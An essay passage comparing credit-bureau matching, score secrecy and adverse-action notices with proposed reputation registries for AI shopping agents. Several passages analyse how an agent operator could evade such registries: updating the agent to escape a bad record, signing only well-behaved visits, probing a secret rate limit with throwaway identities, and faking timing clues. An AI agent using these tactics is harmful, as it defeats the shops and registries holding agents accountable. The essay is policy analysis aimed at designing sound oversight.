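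A classifier trained on recordings from one website did poorly on the other. One trained on Wikipedia visits scored 30 percent on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon visits scored 26 percent on Wikipedia. Scores could also fall when the site stayed the same and only the questions changed. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was one of the easiest models to recognize within either set of Wikipedia questions, at 91 and 97 percent. When the classifier was trained on one set and tested on the other, its score for that model fell below 2 percent. Training on both sets together restored good results. A bureau that collects data from many shops would have an advantage over a shop working alone.

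All of these tests assume that the classifier was trained on every model it encounters. To test it on unknown models, Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and checked whether the classifier rated its visits as less familiar than those of known models. Given one visit of each kind, it ranked them correctly more than 60 percent of the time for most models, where chance would give 50 percent. Its best result was 84 percent, for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. For Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognize when it was known, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets. A person with little credit history at least has her own file, but a bureau that relied on this method would often put a new agent's visits in an established product's file.

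Recognition also takes time. On average, Lugoloobi and colleagues scored 27 percent after 10 recorded actions and needed about 100 to come close to their full result. Wang and colleagues needed about a minute of observation, or three minutes if they used behavior alone, and most of their agents finished a task within three minutes. A gate that must admit or block an agent on its first request cannot use a behavioral fingerprint. The shop could let the agent browse and decide at the checkout, but by then a scraper would have copied much of the catalog.

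### One record for every user of a product

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the software. Suppose 10,000 people use the same shopping assistant, and 100 of them tell it to buy up concert tickets for resale. A ticket shop recognizes the assistant each time, records the abuse and eventually blocks it. The other 9,900 customers are false positives, even though the shop made no matching error.

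Their situation differs from Ramirez's because TransUnion could have cleared nearly all of the people it flagged by comparing one more detail. The 9,900 customers' copies of the assistant run the same model in the same harness, so measuring their clicks and pauses more precisely would probably not separate them from the rest. A shop can see that one copy is trying to buy two tickets and another two hundred, but that is a judgment about the present visit, which the shop could make without any record.

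Sharing a record across copies of an assistant is sometimes right. If a fault in the harness causes the trouble, every copy will misbehave in the same way, so one customer's visit is good evidence about the next customer's. Sharing also helps newcomers, since a person who starts using a well-behaved assistant today benefits from its history. It works badly when the misconduct comes from the instructions, because a reseller could choose the assistant with the best reputation and misuse it until that reputation is ruined for everyone else.

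A bureau could avoid this by keeping a separate record for each customer's copy, but that would be a file about a person. Even a list of the agents someone uses can be revealing. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recognized 50 agents from the size and timing of encrypted messages between user and agent, with an F1 score of 87 percent. They then used the recognized agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups each of 49 real users belonged to. The correct group was among their top three guesses 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They had to infer the agents from intercepted network traffic, whereas a registry that links each agent to its owner would already have the list.

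### When an update breaks the link

People keep their credit files when they move house or change jobs, but an agent known only by its behavior could lose its record whenever its operator changes the software. None of these research groups trained a classifier on one version of a product and tested it on the next, so we can't tell from their work how often this would happen. Wang and colleagues saw little change in most of the commercial agents during their experiments. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which showed seven different browser profiles, probably because OpenAI was changing the system behind it.

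However, small changes in an agent's behavior can make a classifier less reliable. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave four models a standard shopping procedure, such as starting with one short search and checking the results in order. That change alone lowered the classifier's score from 92 to 44 percent. Deliberate changes to an agent's timing also lowered the scores. In both cases, retraining on the new behavior reversed most or all of the drop.

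Retraining takes only about three seconds, but someone first has to supply correctly labeled recordings of the new version. Until then, even if an operator has a year of good conduct, shops could treat its agent as a stranger or as another company's agent. An update would also separate a badly behaved agent from its record, so an operator could update its agent deliberately to escape a bad record, which is a form of whitewashing.

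Once the bureau has recognized the new version, it still has to decide how much weight to give the old record. The update may have fixed the fault that caused the bad marks, or introduced one that wasn't there when the agent earned its good marks.

### What a signature adds

Signing requests, as under Web Bot Auth, solves much of the matching problem. A signature is more like a passport number than like the names TransUnion matched on. It works from the first request, and the operator can keep the same key through every update.

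A signature is not evidence of good conduct, so a bureau would still need records. If it files them by key, a new version of an agent inherits the previous version's good history, even though it may behave quite differently. If an operator uses one key for all its customers, the 9,900 honest ones still share a record with the 100 resellers.

Signing is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that did not take part, and participants can choose which requests to sign. An operator could keep its signed record clean by signing only the visits in which its agent behaved well and sending the rest anonymously. Behavioral fingerprints might catch this, because the unsigned visits would resemble the signed ones. But they would also resemble visits from anyone else running the same software, and anyone can download Browser Use. If a shop attributed an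 unsigned visit to an operator because of that resemblance, it would be doing what TransUnion did to Ramirez. It would be safer for the shop to ask for a signature when it notices the resemblance, much as the car dealer could have asked Ramirez for his date of birth.

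## Secret formulas: the disputes over FICO and SCHUFA scores

A credit bureau can match every record to the right person and still withhold the resulting score from them. For decades most American borrowers could not see their own credit scores, and the FICO formula is still secret. In Germany, borrowers have gone to court to learn how SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, calculates their scores.

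### What scoring replaced

Before credit scoring, a loan officer read each application and decided from experience. Officers disagreed about which facts mattered, and an officer could favor an applicant who belonged to his club. Applicants could not see how lenders decided, and scoring did not change that. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes both methods as opaque. Developers keep their scoring models proprietary, while loan officers often have no consistent method to disclose.

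The company now called FICO began in 1956 as Fair, Isaac. Two years later, Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial credit-scoring system for American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. For the next three decades, a lender that wanted a scoring model usually built one from its own customers' records, sometimes with a consultant's help. It had no practical way to score people who borrowed elsewhere, because their histories were scattered among local bureaus.

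By the late 1980s the national bureaus had gathered those histories, and scoring companies could compute a general score from a bureau's file alone. Two of the first were Fair, Isaac's Prescore and a bankruptcy score that Management Decision Systems introduced in 1987. A lender could buy a score for almost any borrower and mail offers to its competitors' best customers. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, recommended that lenders use general scores for mortgages. A mortgage is usually the largest debt a person takes on, so borrowers began to ask what their scores were.

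### Accuracy and access to credit

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring had affected borrowers. The evidence on accuracy favored scoring. In a controlled experiment at one large card issuer, the scoring system approved 15 percent more applicants than the loan officers did, and after two years the default rate was 11 percent lower. If the officers had approved 1,000 people and 50 had defaulted, the system would have approved 1,150, and about 51 would have defaulted. Fair, Isaac also reported large gains, but it was selling the product. Most of these studies compared scoring alone with judgment alone, so they don't measure how well a loan officer with a score would do. An officer who reads the whole file may notice an error that a scoring model would treat as correct.

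It was harder to show that scoring had given more people credit. Card companies mailed 1.1 billion offers in 1990 and 5.2 billion in 2004, using scores to choose the recipients. But over the same period computing had also become cheaper, and governments had loosened limits on interest rates and on where banks could operate. The Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had probably made credit easier to get, but found no compelling evidence that any demographic group had gained markedly more than the others.

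To study fairness, the Board's staff matched 301,536 people's credit records to Social Security data on race, sex and age. In every group, people with higher scores fell seriously behind on their debts less often. But Black borrowers fell behind more often, on average, than other borrowers with similar scores, and recent immigrants fell behind less often. An immigrant's short American credit file looks like a young person's, and young people tend to repay less reliably.

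The staff had considered auditing the commercial models directly, but they would have needed the race and sex of the people in the developers' samples. Lenders generally may not collect this information, and developers remove the names that would have allowed a match. So the staff built an imitation model from 19 facts in the credit files, and found no sign that any factor in it stood in for race. The length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age, though it also predicted repayment in its own right.

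They nevertheless tested the accuracy of two commercial scores, neither of them FICO's, without knowing the formulas. They needed only the scores and a record of who later repaid. An auditor could test an agent registry the same way if the registry provided old scores and shops reported how the agents behaved afterward.

### E-Loan shows borrowers their scores

In 2000, federal law still did not require credit bureaus to tell consumers their scores. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a public forum on the subject in 1999, and its *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission on Credit Scoring* (2000) recounts what one home buyer said there. He had worked out that the number of credit cards he held could affect his score, but nobody could tell him whether having more would raise or lower it. The mortgage professionals he asked seemed to know less than he did. The FTC also reported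 that some people with fairly high scores had borrowed from subprime lenders, which charge more, apparently because they did not know they might qualify for a cheaper loan.

On February 22, 2000, the online mortgage broker E-Loan began showing people their FICO scores for free. A columnist tried the service for the Los Angeles Times' *Credit Scores as Important as Ever but Harder to Get* (2000). She already knew her score from two years earlier because a mortgage broker had told her, but his only explanation was "Wow! That's great!" Her new score was lower, though still well over 700. From E-Loan's explanations, she guessed that the drop came from two recent card applications and a library that had sent a collection agency after her over some books.

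The service lasted about six weeks. Fair, Isaac's contracts with the bureaus barred lenders from passing scores on to borrowers who merely asked for them. Equifax cut E-Loan off, Trans Union threatened to do the same, and E-Loan ended the service on April 7. E-Loan's chief executive, Chris Larsen, complained that people were "flying blind".

Fair, Isaac's main public argument was that a bare number would confuse people. American Banker's *Full text of letter from Fair, Isaac & Co* (2000) reproduces a letter that company executive Peter McCorkell wrote in May to a California legislator who was considering a disclosure bill. McCorkell argued that only the lender knows how it uses a score, so only the lender can tell an applicant whether she will get the loan and what to do if she doesn't. He supported disclosure by lenders as part of a real mortgage decision but opposed forcing the bureaus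 to disclose scores at other times. His argument had some merit, because each of the three bureaus had its own version of the score, and any of them could change before the borrower applied.

The industry also worried that people who knew too much about the scores might manipulate their records and make the models less predictive. The Los Angeles Times columnist gave the example of a borrower who starts paying on time shortly before she applies for a loan and stops once she has it. Finally, the formula was a trade secret, which a competitor could have copied if it had been disclosed.

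These arguments do not all justify the same amount of secrecy. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold the formula but not the score, because a borrower cannot reconstruct the formula from one three-digit number. If the number alone is confusing, a scorer can add an explanation. The worry about gaming is a reason to withhold the explanation as well, because a borrower who knows what lowered her score knows what to disguise.

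### What happened after disclosure

Fair, Isaac began to disclose more about its scores under public pressure, before any law forced it to. In June 2000 it published a list of the factors in its scores. California's governor signed a score disclosure bill on September 29, according to Fisher's *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005*, a chronology by a campaigner for open scores. In March 2001, Fair, Isaac and Equifax began selling consumers their scores for $12.95, with the top four reasons behind each score and advice on raising it. A company spokesman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Closing in on a key to the consumer kingdom* that Fair, Isaac had not been stonewalling, but had wanted to spare people pieces of scores that might make no sense by themselves. American Banker's *E-Loan Offers Free Credit Scores as Sub for Fair, Isaac* reports that Fair, Isaac still would not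 let E-Loan give Fair, Isaac scores to anyone who asked, so E-Loan gave away another company's imitation.

The California law took effect on July 1, 2001. It required home lenders to give applicants their scores for free, along with the credit information behind them and an explanation, according to Consumers Union's *New Law Will Help Consumers Better Understand How Their Credit Score Affects* (2001). Other Californians could buy a score from a bureau for a small fee.

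Congress followed with two laws, neither of which made anyone publish a formula. According to EPIC's guide to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 2003 law required bureaus throughout the country to disclose a consumer's score, though they could charge for it, and a 2010 law required lenders to disclose the score when they used it to refuse someone or set worse terms. A score disclosure for a home loan must also give the range of possible scores, the date, the source and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries, according to the Federal Reserve's summary of the rules.

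Fair, Isaac could therefore disclose scores and still easily keep its formula secret. It also gained a new product by selling consumers the scores that E-Loan had briefly given them for free.

The company was partly right about confusion. California's *Civil Code section 1785.15.2* lets a bureau supply a score from a different model than the lender used, as long as it warns the consumer. A borrower could therefore pay for a score that no lender would ever look at. In 2004 the Consumer Federation of America published a survey showing that most Americans did not understand credit scores, even when they thought they knew a lot about credit. But people had been confused before disclosure too. The Los Angeles columnist had heard from readers who were proud of closing several card accounts at once to raise their scores, which often lowers a score because any remaining debt then takes up more of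 the available credit. By December 2001 California lenders were coping with disclosure better than many had expected, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CA Lenders Adjusting Well To Credit Score Disclosures* (2001).

Whether disclosure led to gaming is less clear. In the Federal Reserve's records from June 2003 to December 2004, higher scores still went with fewer defaults, although FICO scores had by then been on sale for more than two years. That makes a collapse in accuracy unlikely. But the study did not test FICO's own score or compare accuracy before and after disclosure, and many borrowers had probably never bought a score, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

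A better argument against the gaming worry applies at least to payment history, the heaviest factor in the FICO score. A borrower who wants a long record of paying on time has to pay on time for years, and by then she is the kind of borrower the lender wants. Senator Charles Schumer made roughly this point at a congressional hearing, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2856—Fair Credit Full Disclosure Act* (2000). He argued that disclosure would help people improve their credit behavior and that only cynics would call this manipulation. His argument is weaker for factors that a borrower can change without becoming more likely to repay, such as which lender holds her debt.

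Openness about one factor even led to a better model. Scores used to fall each time a lender requested a person's credit report, because people in financial trouble often apply for credit in many places. Consumers realized they were losing points just for comparing mortgage offers. The industry then changed its models to count several similar requests within about two weeks as one.

A shopping agent could easily run into the same problem. If it checks the price of a headset at 30 shops in a minute, a registry that counts page requests may lower its score for doing what its user asked. The agent's operator is most likely to notice the mistake, but only if the operator can find out that page requests affect the score.

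### SCHUFA in court

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in January 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its scoring formula secret. A woman had at first failed to get financing for a car because SCHUFA had given out incorrect information about her. SCHUFA later told her what data it held and what her scores were, but she also wanted to know how it had calculated them. The court decided that German law entitled her to the data behind the scores, so that she could find errors, but not to the formula, which in the court's view included how much each item counted toward her scores and the choice of comparison groups.

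The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, changed the dispute by restricting decisions that a computer makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA responded that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected this defense in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA, which declined to disclose the details of its calculation. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which does not know how SCHUFA computed the score.

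The ruling does not ban credit scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or when the person explicitly consents. The ruling also applies only when a decision draws strongly on the score. A bank that treats the score as one minor factor may not meet that test, and national courts have to decide where the line falls.

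In February 2025 the same court clarified what explanation people are owed. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Sending the formula would not have been enough, since most people could not understand it, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be.

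The court also held that a company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that a country may not decide the question in advance. A bureau may still be able to keep its formula from a customer, but the authority or a court now decides whether it can.

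SCHUFA has since become more open. The score it introduced in 2026 runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve published criteria, including missed payments, the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. Consumers can see how many points they received for each criterion, which is more than the German court required in 2014 and more than FICO tells Americans. They can also object to particular criteria. For example, someone who has just moved for a better job may reasonably ask why the move should lower their score.

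### The score, the data, the factors and the formula

People in these disputes asked for four different things: the score, which was the subject of the E-Loan affair; the data, which the German court granted access to; the factors, which Fair, Isaac published in 2000; and the formula, which nobody has made FICO publish. Each would be useful to the operator of an agent but would also tell an attacker something.

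| What a registry discloses | Use to an honest operator | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Learning that there is a problem | Feedback on each experiment |
| The data | Finding visits by someone else's agent | Learning which actions the registry noticed |
| The factors | Knowing what to fix | Knowing what to fake |
| The formula | Predicting the effect of a change | Planning the cheapest way past a gate |

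Suppose a registry lowers the score of the shopping assistant that reloads a ticket shop's seating plan forty times a minute. If the operator learns only that the score fell from 70 to 45, it knows something is wrong but not what. If it also learns that the factor was "excessive page requests", it can slow the assistant down. But if a third of the recorded visits came from another company's agent built on the same software, the operator would need the registry's data to discover this. It hardly needs the formula, though a rough idea of the weights would help it decide which fault to fix first.

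*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) similarly distinguishes between understanding a decision and being able to challenge it. An applicant whose lender cites "insufficient credit history" has a reason, but she cannot check whether the lender assessed her history correctly. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. In the cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of 109 when they had obtained at least some evidence about the system and 1 of 11 when they had none. The difference is probably exaggerated, because people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and keep fighting, and Stewart coded all the cases alone.

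Stewart proposes giving affected people a right to test the system by submitting changed facts and seeing whether the outcome changes, without seeing the formula. This resembles the explanation that the EU court suggested in the Austrian case, except that the person chooses the questions. The right would suit an operator well, because the operator could ask what its score would be at ten page loads a minute, or without the three visits it disputes.

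Unfortunately, it would help an attacker just as much. A consumer has one credit file, which changes slowly, so she learns little about the formula by watching her score. An attacker can start a hundred agents in an afternoon. If a score simply adds up points for ten behaviors, an attacker can work out how changing each behavior affects the score with eleven agents, one that behaves normally and ten that each change a different behavior. Disclosing agents' scores freely and immediately could therefore reveal much of the formula. A registry could reduce the risk by showing scores only to verified operators, after a delay, or in broad bands. Stewart similarly proposes that licensed representatives do the testing where the risks of open access are high.

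Keeping the score secret does not stop such experiments, because an attacker can learn from being blocked. Suppose a gate blocks any agent that loads more than a secret number of pages a minute, somewhere between 1 and 64. A scraper tries 32. If the gate lets it through, it tries 48 next, and otherwise 16. It needs at most six tries to find the limit, and it can discard each identity that gets blocked. An honest operator will not sacrifice its identities like this, so it may stay well below the limit or cross it by accident. A secret limit can therefore hurt the honest operator more than the scraper.

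Secrecy is more useful when a registry relies on many small clues, such as the pauses between clicks. These take longer to discover, and an attacker who knows about them can easily fake them by adding random delays. Fair, Isaac's worry about gaming applies to such clues, so the registry would have good reason to keep them secret and change them often. But that worry is a poor argument for hiding a limit on page requests, because an agent can satisfy the limit only by making fewer requests, which is what the shop wants. A registry could therefore publish the rules that agents must follow and keep secret the clues it uses to catch impostors.

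In his draft standard for agent scores, Hood even treats published methods as a defense against inflated scores, because they let outsiders audit the issuer, which may be inflating the scores itself. He also wants issuers to give no weight to what an agent claims about itself, since an agent can make such claims with no effort.

### A registry's score under EU law

Suppose a shop in Vienna has its network provider automatically block every agent whose registry score is below 50. The score alone then decides who is blocked, so the shop draws on it about as strongly as possible. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the registry makes an automated decision when it computes the score, and it would keep its duties even though the shop chose the cutoff. The court's concern about a gap also applies, since the shop probably cannot explain a score it bought. The answer is less clear if the shop feeds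 the score into a fraud system along with many other signals.

The GDPR protects only natural persons, however, so if the registry keeps a single score for a software company's shopping assistant, the company cannot use either judgment to demand an explanation. A freelance programmer who runs an agent under her own name has a better case, because the agent's record may count as personal data about her. A customer also has a better case if the registry scores her own copy of an assistant and links it to her identity, as Experian's binding of people to their agents might allow.

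She would still have to show that the refusal affected her seriously. Failing to buy one headset at one shop probably would not count, but losing access to hundreds of shops through the same network might, especially if she relies on an agent because a disability makes websites hard to use. The Austrian dispute began with a contract for €10 a month, which suggests that the sum need not be large.

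If the customer won the right to an explanation, she might learn that her assistant had reloaded a page too often. But she could only forward the explanation to the operator, the company that made the assistant, because only the operator could repair the software.

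## Adverse-action notices and the duty to give reasons

Two federal laws in the United States entitle a refused borrower to an explanation without going to court, which people in Germany and Austria had to do. The explanation comes in an adverse-action notice, which a company must send after it refuses a borrower or worsens her terms. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, she learns which credit bureau's report counted against her, so that she can check it for errors. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, she learns the lender's main reasons. Lenders often combine the two notices in one letter, which makes them easy to confuse.

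### Two laws and two duties

In the 1960s, credit bureaus and investigators working for insurers filled their files with gossip, including what neighbors said about a person's drinking or marriage. People usually could not see their own files, and someone who lost a job or an insurance policy because of a report might never learn that the report existed.

Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under section 1681m of the U.S. Code, anyone who refuses a consumer even partly because of a credit report must tell her so and give her the bureau's name, address and telephone number. They must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors. If they used a credit score, they must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

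The Equal Credit Opportunity Act addressed a different abuse. Lenders often refused to lend to married women in their own names, or ignored part of a wife's income. Congress banned discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974. Two years later it added race, religion, age and other traits, and required lenders to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under both laws, gives two purposes for this requirement in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022): lenders who have to explain their refusals are less likely to discriminate, and applicants can correct a lender who acted on wrong information.

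Under Regulation B (the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*), a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must give the specific main reasons for an adverse action, or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. Telling her that she missed the qualifying score is not enough.

| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|
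| Who must send the notice | Anyone who acts on a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers | Lenders |
| What triggers it | A decision that rests at least partly on a report | A refusal of credit or worse terms, with or without a report |
| Main content | The bureau's name, any score used, and the rights to a free copy and a dispute | The specific main reasons |
| Whom it protects | Consumers | Consumers and businesses |

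Complying with one law does not satisfy the other. If a lender refuses someone because her report lists unpaid debts, it has to tell her both that it used a report from Equifax and that the unpaid debts were the reason. Listing the factors that lowered her credit score may not be enough, because the lender may have refused her over something outside the score, such as her income.

The last row of the table matters for agents because many operators are companies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice duty does not cover business transactions. Regulation B does cover businesses that apply for credit, but a company with more than $1 million in yearly revenue gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

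A person's rights can also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower after looking at her rental history. If the record came from a credit bureau, she learns the bureau's name and can dispute the record there. If it came straight from her landlord, she has no bureau to complain to if the record is wrong, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act only requires the lender to disclose the nature of the information if she asks in writing.

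### How a dispute works

Until 1996 a bureau only had to investigate a dispute within "a reasonable period of time". Congress then set deadlines, which are now in the U.S. Code under *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The bureau may not charge a consumer for disputing an entry. It must send her dispute and any evidence she provided to the furnisher, the company that supplied the entry, within five business days. The bureau has 30 days in total to investigate, or 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time.

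If a disputed entry in a consumer's file turns out to be wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. The bureau cannot restore a deleted entry unless the furnisher certifies that it is accurate. The consumer can ask the bureau to tell anyone who received her report in the past six months about the deletion. If the bureau decides the entry is right, she can add a short statement of her side to the file. The bureau may drop a frivolous dispute, but it must give her its reasons within five business days.

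The deadline favors the consumer, since the bureau has to delete an entry if the furnisher does not answer in time. But the procedure works only if the bureau follows it. In a lawsuit described in the law firm Goodwin's review of 2025, the CFPB accuses Experian of failing to tell furnishers about disputed information in more than 2 million cases and of missing deadlines more than 100,000 times. The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepted furnishers' answers when it had reason to doubt them. Experian answered the complaint in November 2025. In January 2025, Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty over similar failings, including what the CFPB called "excessive deference to furnishers". These cases give reason to doubt Hood's view that the bureaus' dispute processes would be a strength in scoring agents.

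It is hard to tell how often notices lead to corrections. The number of disputes does not measure this, because people can dispute an entry without having received a notice. The Federal Trade Commission's accuracy study shows that many files contain something worth disputing. But the people who got their reports changed in that study had an expert's help and had not started from a refusal letter, so it is unclear whether a letter would have prompted them to look. A notice also has to reach the person, and in Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud cases many did not.

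### Turning lost points into reasons

With a simple scorecard, a lender can find its reasons for a refusal by subtraction. The applicant it refused with a score of 55 had lost 40 points on payment history, 35 on credit use and 10 on account age. The lender ranks these losses and gives payment history as its first reason, credit use as its second and perhaps account age as its third.

The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes a slightly different calculation. The lender compares her points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose those who barely passed averaged 35 points for payment history, 32 for credit use and 15 for account age.

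| Factor | Her points | Lost against the maximum | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Credit use | 10 | 35 | 32 | 22 |
| Account age | 25 | 10 | 15 | None |

Credit use now comes first, and account age drops out because her accounts are older than those of most people who barely passed. These reasons seem more useful to her. Comparing with the maximum tends to select the factor that carries the most points, since even successful applicants lose many points on it. A lender may use another method only if its results are substantially similar to those of the two methods in the commentary, so a lender that compares with the maximum should check how often its reasons differ from theirs.

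Subtraction works because each row of a scorecard adds its points independently. Many newer models do not work that way. Suppose a model starts every applicant at 100 and takes off 30 points if she has recent late payments, a nearly full card, or both. This applicant has both, so she scores 70 and misses the cutoff of 80.

The lender could look for the reason by changing one factor at a time. Removing the late payments leaves the score at 70 because the card is still full, and emptying the card leaves it at 70 because of the late payments. By this test, neither factor affected the score, so the lender would find no reason for refusing her.

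A common alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Late payments lower her score by 30 points if the lender counts them first and by nothing if it counts them second, which averages to 15. The full card also gets 15, so the lender can name both factors and account for all 30 points she lost. But if she pays off her card expecting to gain 15 points, her score will stay at 70.

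An accurate reason would be that she had late payments and a nearly full card, either of which alone was enough to refuse her. A plain list of factors cannot express this. When a model has hundreds of factors, lenders also usually have to estimate Shapley values rather than calculate them exactly. The CFPB warned in 2022 that such explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy.

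### What the reasons leave out

Even a correct reason may not help the applicant much. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary also recommends giving no more than about four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) criticized this kind of disclosure because a person can learn which factors mattered without learning how the model combined them or why it makes sense to use them. They also wanted companies to document the choices they made while building the model.

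*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines the conditions under which a list of factors can guide anyone. A change in a factor must correspond to something the person can do, and doing it must not make another factor worse. For example, a borrower who is told she has too many accounts may close two cards and lower her score. The model must also stay the same long enough for her effort to count. Someone who spends a year paying down a card may find that the lender has since changed its model.

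Despite these criticisms, a notice can help people find errors, though I don't expect a short list of factors to tell them how to qualify next time. If a woman who has never missed a payment receives a letter citing late payments, she knows that something in her file is wrong, even if she doesn't know the model's weights. The duty to give reasons may also help before anyone reads a letter, because a lender has to find out why its model refuses people.

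Vague reasons are harder to defend because they also make errors difficult to spot. Many lenders pick their reasons from a standard checklist in Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the example of a model that turns someone down because of her profession. A lender that ticked "insufficient projected income" would probably be breaking the law, even if it believed that her profession would limit her earnings. Similarly, if a card company cut a customer's limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing credit lines partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

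### The withdrawn circulars and the new Regulation B

The 2022 circular dealt with models so complex that the lender could not identify the reasons for its decisions. The CFPB concluded that complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from doing so. The 2023 circular added that a lender cannot tick the nearest item on the checklist if that item does not accurately describe its reason.

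Neither is in force. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with a circular on how bureaus should investigate disputes and an opinion on matching records by name alone, the practice that led TransUnion to flag Sergio Ramirez. It withdrew 67 documents in all, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

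The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal duties of their own, so withdrawing them left lenders' duties unchanged. The statute and regulation they interpreted still require specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, published advice for lawyers who want to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC (2025)). However, lenders now have less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue them over a vague letter.

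The CFPB (2026) changed Regulation B in April with a rule on unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It did not address the duty to give reasons, but it may make those reasons less useful. The agency now takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover a neutral practice that unintentionally harms one group more than another. An applicant might learn from her letter that the lender used a factor with such an effect, and still have no claim under Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on October 29.

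Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from January 1, 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used, and let her correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An applicant who sees the data can check whether the late payments it lists are her own. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

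Meanwhile, complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). Most concern credit reporting. According to Goodwin, monthly credit-reporting complaints rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. This almost sevenfold increase is a poor measure of changes in the quality of credit files. The CFPB blamed part of the increase on credit repair firms and social media influencers when it changed its complaint portal in June 2026. AI has also made complaints easier to write. Some bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share the same phrases, and people can use ChatGPT to word each one differently.

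### A notice for a refused agent

No US law clearly requires a shop to explain why it turned an agent away. Refusing to sell someone a concert ticket is not refusing her credit, so Regulation B does not apply, and whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies depends on whether an agent's score can count as a consumer report. The likely exception is a lender that refuses a store card because it distrusts the agent applying on a customer's behalf. That lender has refused the customer credit, so it would owe her specific reasons under Regulation B, and "low agent score" would probably not be specific enough.

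In other cases a registry and its shops would have to adopt a notice voluntarily or under a new law. Suppose a ticket shop refuses the shopping assistant that reloads a seating plan forty times a minute. The shop requires a score of 50, and the assistant's has fallen to 45. The notice could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipients | The agent and its operator in full; the customer in one plain sentence |
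| Decision | Checkout refused at 10:02 by the ticket shop, which requires a score of 50 |
| Scorer | The registry's name and contact address; score of 45, computed at 10:01 |
| Reasons | Standard code for excessive page requests; 40 a minute observed, 10 allowed |
| Evidence | 90 visits on two days, of which 60 carried the operator's signature and 30 matched its agent only by behavior |
| Dispute | A web address that accepts the operator's own logs; decision within one day |
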